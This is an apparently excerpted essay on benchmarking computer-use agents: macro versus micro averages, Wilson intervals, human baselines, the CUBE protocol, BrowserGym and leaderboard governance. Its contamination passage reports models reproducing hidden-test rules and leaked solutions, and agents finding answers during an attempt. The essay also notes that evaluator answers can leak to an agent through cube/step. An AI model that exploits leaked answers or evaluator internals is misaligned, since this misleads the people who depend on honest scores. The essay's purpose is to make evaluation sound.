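The disagreement comes from the 12 tasks that join a desktop and a phone. They make up 4% of all tasks but have one of the seven columns to themselves, so each counts as much in the macro-average as four single-platform tasks. Opus completed 10 of the 12 and Astra seven. On the other 288, Astra completed 194 and Opus 190, which puts Astra one task ahead overall.

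The macro-average is appropriate if work across devices makes up a seventh of what the reader cares about, and the micro-average is appropriate if it makes up a twenty-fifth. Readers who have the separate columns can apply their own weights, as they can for platforms, but benchmark designers should choose the main average before they see any results.

### How much could be chance

Even the right average can rest on too few tasks. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With a success rate p on n tasks and z = 1.96, it is

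[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| OS-Omni result | Successes | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, desktop and phone | 10 of 12 | 83.3 | 55–95 |
| Astra, desktop and phone | 7 of 12 | 58.3 | 32–81 |
| Opus, macOS | 26 of 48 | 54.2 | 40–67 |
| Astra, all tasks | 201 of 300 | 67.0 | 61–72 |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal, but that alone doesn't prove the two agents are equally good. Both attempted the same 12 tasks, so it is better to compare them task by task. The strongest case for Opus would be that it completed all seven tasks Astra completed and three more. If the agents were equally good, each of those three tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and all three would favour the same agent a quarter of the time. So the result that puts Opus first in the macro-average could easily be luck.

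The macOS gap is more convincing. People completed 79.8% of those tasks, well above the top of Opus's interval.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. Astra's scores over five runs had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so its results on those 50 tasks are stable. But if it completes 44 of the 50, the interval still runs from 76% to 94%, because another 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. Running the same 50 tasks five times doesn't narrow that interval as much as running 250 different tasks would.

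Even these intervals are too narrow. They are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of computer work, but people wrote and selected them. Ten versions of one calendar task also provide less information than ten unrelated tasks.

Benchmarks with more tasks cost more to run. *cua-speedrun* reports that running GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of long tasks costs about $4,000. To reduce such costs, it selects 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks to reproduce the results of the full set. The smaller set cut the running time by 85%, and its estimates were off by 2.2 points on average for models that weren't used to choose the tasks.

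That figure may be partly due to luck, since the same method was off by more than four points with 49 or 51 tasks. A reduced set like this can tell a strong agent from a weak one, but it can't reliably rank agents a point or two apart.

### What a human score means

The people in these studies had different skills and goals. OS-Omni's testers had basic software skills and had never seen the tasks. OSWorld-Human's two graduate students were looking for the shortest possible route. *OSExpert* compared agents with experts. An agent could beat OS-Omni's testers and still be much worse than the experts in *OSExpert*.

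OS-Omni's testers averaged 76.5% over all tasks, a reasonable estimate of how an ordinary user would do with unfamiliar software. They would probably have scored higher if they had first spent an hour with each program. Some models have trained on similar environments, so an agent that beats a first-time user may simply have had more practice.

A human score should come with how many people were tested, how many attempted each task, and how much their results varied. None of OS-Omni's human scores for single platforms corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 48, possibly because some tasks had several testers or not everyone attempted every task. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for the human score.

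Time limits also matter. On OS-Omni's single-platform tasks, agents may take 300 steps of up to three minutes each, or 15 hours in principle. People needed about 201 seconds on average. If human testers have to stop after ten minutes, or give up out of boredom, their score partly measures patience. A fair comparison would give people enough time that almost nobody runs out, and report how long they took.

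People should also start from the same state and be scored by the same evaluator as the agents, as Shen and colleagues recommend. An evaluator that rejects valid work lowers the human score too, so an old human score is unreliable once somebody has repaired the tasks. Developers still compare results on OSWorld-Verified with the 72.36% that people scored on the original OSWorld. Some of those human failures may have come from tasks that the 2025 rebuild fixed, so people might score higher on the current version. Testing a few dozen new people could settle this for far less than it costs to build another benchmark.

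## One shared test set or a shared protocol

*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 300 benchmarks for AI agents already exist. A unified benchmark can mean a single set of tasks that everyone runs, such as the 300 in OS-Omni. It can also mean a shared protocol, a technical standard that lets the same software run many separate suites and record their results in one format. CUBE, short for Common Unified Benchmark Environments, is one such protocol.

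Lacoste and colleagues want to reduce what they call the integration tax, the work of writing a connector between each benchmark and every platform that runs it. Each benchmark comes with its own software, so ten benchmarks and five platforms could need 50 connectors. With a common protocol, each benchmark and each platform needs only one, for a total of 15.

The two ideas are compatible, since somebody could package OS-Omni for CUBE. But they solve different problems.

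### How a protocol runs a task

Suppose a CUBE benchmark includes the earlier task of changing cell B4 to 120 and saving the file. The harness and the benchmark then exchange a fixed series of calls:

1. The harness starts the benchmark. The package states what it needs, such as a virtual machine, and separate software provides this on a laptop or in the cloud. Anything that all tasks share, such as WebArena's websites, starts once at this stage.
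2. `cube/tasks` returns the list of tasks. `cube/spawn` takes a task's identifier, and optionally a number that fixes any random choices, and returns an address for a new copy of the task.
3. `cube/reset` restores the starting state and returns the first observation, here a screenshot of the open spreadsheet.
4. `tools/list` returns the available actions, and `tools/call` carries one out, such as the click on B4. Both calls come from MCP, the standard that OSWorld-MCP's tools also use.
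5. `cube/evaluate` runs the task's evaluator and returns a reward, along with whether the task has ended.
6. `cube/close` cleans up the task, and `cube/shutdown` stops the benchmark.

Another call, `cube/step`, carries out an action and evaluates the result. It can also return extra information, including the evaluator's code and the correct answer, for a model that analyses failures. A harness must remove this information before it passes the observation to the agent, or the agent could read the answer.

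CUBE requires every package to include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that solves them with a reward of 1.0. This catches a broken reset or an evaluator that rejects the known solution, but not an evaluator that accepts everything. OS-Omni's annotators also checked that typical failures didn't pass, and CUBE could do the same by requiring a second scripted agent that should score zero.

### What similar projects standardise

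BrowserGym does for web suites much of what CUBE aims to do for all agent benchmarks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse et al., 2024) gives six web suites a common interface. Whoever writes a task supplies two functions. `setup()` brings the browser to the starting point and returns the goal, and `validate()` runs after every action and returns a reward and whether the task is over.

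Each task's author decides when `validate()` ends the task. If it ends the task as soon as the result is right, the agent never has to recognise that it has finished. In OS-Omni, the agent has to decide when to stop, and the evaluator runs only afterwards. CUBE allows either design, so two suites can follow the protocol and still differ in whether they test this skill.

AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion, runs the experiments and records the software versions used for each result. It can also repeat an agent's earlier actions on the same task and show what has changed, which helps researchers tell whether a different result comes from the website or the model.

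ScreenSuite is a package of 13 existing benchmarks, ranging from questions about screenshots to full desktop tasks. In all of the GUI tests, Hugging Face gives the model only screenshots, even where the original benchmark supplied more. Mind2Web, for example, originally let a model choose an element from a list, while ScreenSuite requires a click inside the element's box. Hugging Face acknowledges that this is much harder and that the scores don't match those published elsewhere. A "Mind2Web score" can therefore come from either of two different tests. *CUA-Lite* mostly avoids this problem by running most of its 12 benchmarks unchanged in their own environments.

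*UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, is a single suite of 116 tasks in 36 apps, with a common way of preparing and checking tasks on iPhones and other iOS devices. Its software sets up accounts and data on a physical device, and afterwards undoes lasting changes such as following a podcast. Evaluators combine rules about the text on screen with a model's judgement of the images. The researchers revised each task's criteria until the evaluators' verdicts matched people's on five recorded attempts. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they tuned the criteria on those same attempts.

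| Project | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Omni | Tasks, starting states and evaluators on six platforms | How to weight the platforms |
| CUBE | Calls for listing, resetting, acting and scoring; how a package states its needs | Difficulty, evaluator quality, choice of tools |
| BrowserGym and AgentLab | Browser observations and actions; records of experiments | Each suite's step limit and evaluators; everything outside the browser |
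| ScreenSuite | Screenshot-only input for 13 benchmarks | Agreement with the original scores |
| UINavBench | Preparation, clean-up and screen checks on iOS | Other platforms |

### The case for one set of tasks

The argument for a single set runs as follows:

1. Two systems' scores are comparable only if both tried the same tasks under the same conditions.
2. Developers choose which suites to report, and they choose differently.
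3. So everyone should run one set.

The premises are right, but they support using common tasks rather than a single test set. If two systems are both tested on OSWorld and WorkArena, readers can compare them on each. A single set would add agreement on which tasks to run, which is very valuable. If two developers each picked five suites at random from 300, there would be more than a 90% chance that they had none in common. Real choices are far less random, but each new suite makes overlap less likely.

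The case against a single set is about what happens once everyone uses it:

1. Developers gain more from tuning their systems to a test when more people rely on it.
2. Tuning makes the score a worse guide to other work.
3. So a single set becomes less informative as it becomes more important.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that researchers have documented agents exploiting fixed environments in games and robotics. Lacoste and colleagues warn that standard test sets tend to "calcify" and become less representative of real-world performance. These are strong arguments against a test set that never changes, but weaker ones against a set that its makers keep updating.

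A shared test set can also be too easy from the start. According to El Filali and Bedar, Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, advises that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. The best model on OS-Omni's first release averaged 68.5%. The benchmark's Linux tasks in particular may not separate the leading models for long.

A shared test set also needs weights to produce a single score. The choice of weights alone can determine which model ranks first, as OS-Omni's two averages showed.

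### What a protocol can't make comparable

The argument for a protocol also has three steps:

1. Connecting a new suite takes so much work that researchers run only a few.
2. A protocol reduces that work.
3. So researchers will run more suites, and the narrowness of each will matter less.

BrowserGym provides some evidence that testing on a single suite can hide differences between models. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compared six models across its suites, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on almost all of them. On one level of WorkArena, it scored 39.1% against 8.5% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did better on tasks that depended on vision.

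However, the last step depends on which suites people package. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists four GUI packages for CUBE: OSWorld, MiniWoB++, WebArena-Verified and WorkArena. A developer could run all four without testing an agent on Windows, macOS or a phone.

CUBE is also still in alpha, and its interfaces may change, according to AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard* page. In June 2026, OSWorld's entry in the CUBE registry was marked "degraded" and allowed only one task at a time, while the entry for *WebArena Verified* was active and allowed four. Neither entry had received any results for its journal of repeated runs. Lacoste and colleagues had published their proposal only in March, so this is weak evidence about whether researchers will adopt it.

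Even a widely used protocol wouldn't make the suites equally hard. An agent can earn a reward of 1 on MiniWoB++ by completing a small exercise with a suggested limit of 10 steps, while the same reward on the hardest level of WorkArena requires completing a business workflow with a limit of 50. An average over the two needs weights, as an average over OS-Omni's platforms does.

Evaluators also differ in accuracy. Four of the five benchmarks in Dong and colleagues' audit are available through BrowserGym. The audit found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena but several on each of the other three, and a shared interface would not have prevented them. AI Alliance, which hosts CUBE, calls it "HTTP for benchmarks". Just as HTTP delivers web pages whether or not they are accurate, a shared protocol can run a benchmark whether or not its evaluator is correct.

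### Contamination

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing, which is tuning a model to a test, from benchleaking, which is training it on the test's own items. Benchmaxxing can involve nothing worse than practising similar tasks.

The evidence comes from coding and text benchmarks. When researchers slightly changed 89 familiar coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder. Stronger evidence comes from a set of 63 command-line tasks. The model's output included rules found only in hidden tests on nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor. In one case, the output listed the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music. Those could have been guesses, because choral ranges are fairly standard. But an earlier study that the paper cites found that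 the model kept following such rules even after researchers edited the task to contradict them, which is hard to explain as guessing.

Leaks can also change rankings. One base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known coding test and their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of four models. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without the leak.

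A leak probably helps less in most GUI tasks, because an agent that remembers the finished spreadsheet still has to produce it. A leak helps more when the task is a question with a short answer, or when the agent remembers what the evaluator checks.

An agent with internet access can also find test material during the attempt. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of this: the agent's search results point to pages about the benchmark, a page contains the question or its source, or a page gives the answer. OSWorld is exposed because anyone can download its starting files and reference results from Hugging Face. Dong and colleagues recommend that self-hosted suites allow connections only to approved addresses. That doesn't work for tasks on the live web, where looking things up is part of the task, so they recommend dated tasks and answers there.

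A shared protocol could make contamination worse. Lacoste and colleagues designed CUBE for training as well as evaluation, and the call that returns a verdict also returns the training reward. BrowserGym's metadata includes a suggested split between training and test tasks, but CUBE's registry has no field for one. Adding the field would be easy, but it would help only if developers respected the split.

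### New versions and hidden tasks

OS-Omni releases tasks in waves of 300 to keep the benchmark from becoming outdated. Each wave is a fixed set, and Shen and colleagues report every score with the version of the task set. Later waves will have more mock applications and harder tasks, but the method for running and scoring them will stay the same.

Releasing new versions keeps the test useful, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. If one agent scores 68% on v1 and a later agent scores 68% on v2, the later one is probably better, but nobody can say by how much without running the older agent on v2. If the older agent scored 50% there, the newer one would be 18 points ahead on the same tasks. Evaluators should therefore run a few older agents on every new version, before developers withdraw those agents.

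*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) keeps more of the test constant. It starts from OSWorld and produces new tasks in rounds, but compares rounds only on the same eight applications, so that new software doesn't affect the comparison. It also reports which of a task's requirements the evaluator can't check. Because the eight applications are fixed, however, the comparison can't expand to cover a wider range of software.

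New versions still leak once they are public. A benchmark's makers could make it harder to tune agents to the test by keeping some tasks hidden and running the agents themselves. But outsiders can't find faults in tasks they can't see, and Dong and colleagues' audit was only possible because the attempts were public. Hidden tasks also don't stay completely hidden, because evaluators who test a commercial model over the internet send every instruction and screenshot to the developer's servers.

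It seems best to publish each hidden set when the next one replaces it. Outsiders could then audit the old tasks and correct the old scores, while current scores would come from tasks that developers could not have downloaded.

### Websites, licences and Apple hardware

Keeping even a fixed set of tasks working takes a lot of labour. OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its first release. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people needed roughly two months for the 2025 repairs. By then, speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required, a car rental site had added a CAPTCHA, and NBA.com blocked visitors from some places. Where possible, the team changed the evaluators and left the tasks alone, so that scores would stay roughly continuous with earlier ones.

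Offline copies, such as those *CUA-Lite* uses to run WebVoyager, prevent this kind of drift but are somewhat less realistic. A suite that uses live services has to limit its effects on them. Agrawal and colleagues exclude payments and warn that even playing a song thousands of times could make it look more popular than it is.

Licences also limit who can run a shared set. OS-Omni's users have to activate Windows themselves, and they need Apple hardware for the macOS and iOS tasks. Those tasks make up 96 of the 300, so a laboratory without a Mac can't produce the overall score. CUBE's registry records separate licences for a benchmark's tasks and for the code that packages them, which is useful for companies. But the licence for OSWorld's tasks is self-reported, and the proposed hardware field covers only memory, graphics processors and disk space, so it can't record that a benchmark needs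 a Mac.

Physical devices are harder still. UINavBench, by Agrawal and colleagues at Apple, provides a real device for each attempt and controls it remotely. Other laboratories may find that set-up hard to copy. One organisation with enough Apple machines could run the tests for everyone, which would also make it practical to keep tasks hidden.

### Who runs the evaluation

Model developers run many of the published evaluations themselves. They know how to get the best from their own models, but they also choose the settings and decide which results to publish. According to Steel's tracker, Anthropic replaced an earlier OSWorld-Verified score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview after revising its harness. The revision may well have fixed real faults, but competitors' older scores didn't benefit from it.

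Even the number of tasks can vary. OSWorld has eight Google Drive tasks that often fail to start, so Xie and colleagues accept results on either 369 or 361 tasks and ask developers to state which they used. An agent that completes 300 of the 361 scores 83.1%, but on the full set it could score from 81.3% to 83.5%, depending on how many of the other eight it completes.

XLANG Lab found that when everyone ran their own evaluations, people who discovered faults had little reason to report them, so they repaired their own copies. Some changed tasks to get higher scores. Over time, results reported under the same benchmark name came from different tests.

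For the verified leaderboard, XLANG Lab itself runs the agent on a common cloud platform, with up to 50 machines at once. The developer must let the lab publish the agent's code but can keep the model private. Trusted institutions may instead send their monitoring data and trajectories. This exception is convenient for large companies but provides a weaker check, because a trajectory shows what happened in one attempt, but not how many other attempts the developer left out.

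A central evaluator can also have a stake in the results. XLANG Lab, for example, hosts OpenCUA, one of the agents it evaluated. It publishes the code and trajectories, so others can look for unequal treatment.

Independent runs can also reveal costs that developers leave out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models with two agent programs on 300 live web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of them with one program for $246 and 40.0% with the other for $1,577, a difference of ten tasks and $1,331.

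A score that appears in several places isn't necessarily confirmed. Epoch AI, for example, takes its OSWorld 2.0 results from the public leaderboard, so the two sources report the same measurement. BrowserGym's leaderboard is more helpful because it shows the range of scores from reproduced runs beside the original score.

European law doesn't settle who should run these tests or how. As El Filali and Bedar explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but it doesn't specify which ones. Even with an excellent protocol, a provider could still be running a weak benchmark.

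Running every system centrally would be expensive, but an evaluator could check developers' results by rerunning a random sample of tasks. If an agent completes 80% of 300 tasks, its score on a sample of 50 will usually fall between 70% and 90%. A sample that size can expose a gross exaggeration, but not one of a few points. Developers should therefore publish their result for each task, so that the evaluator can compare both sets of results on the same 50 tasks.
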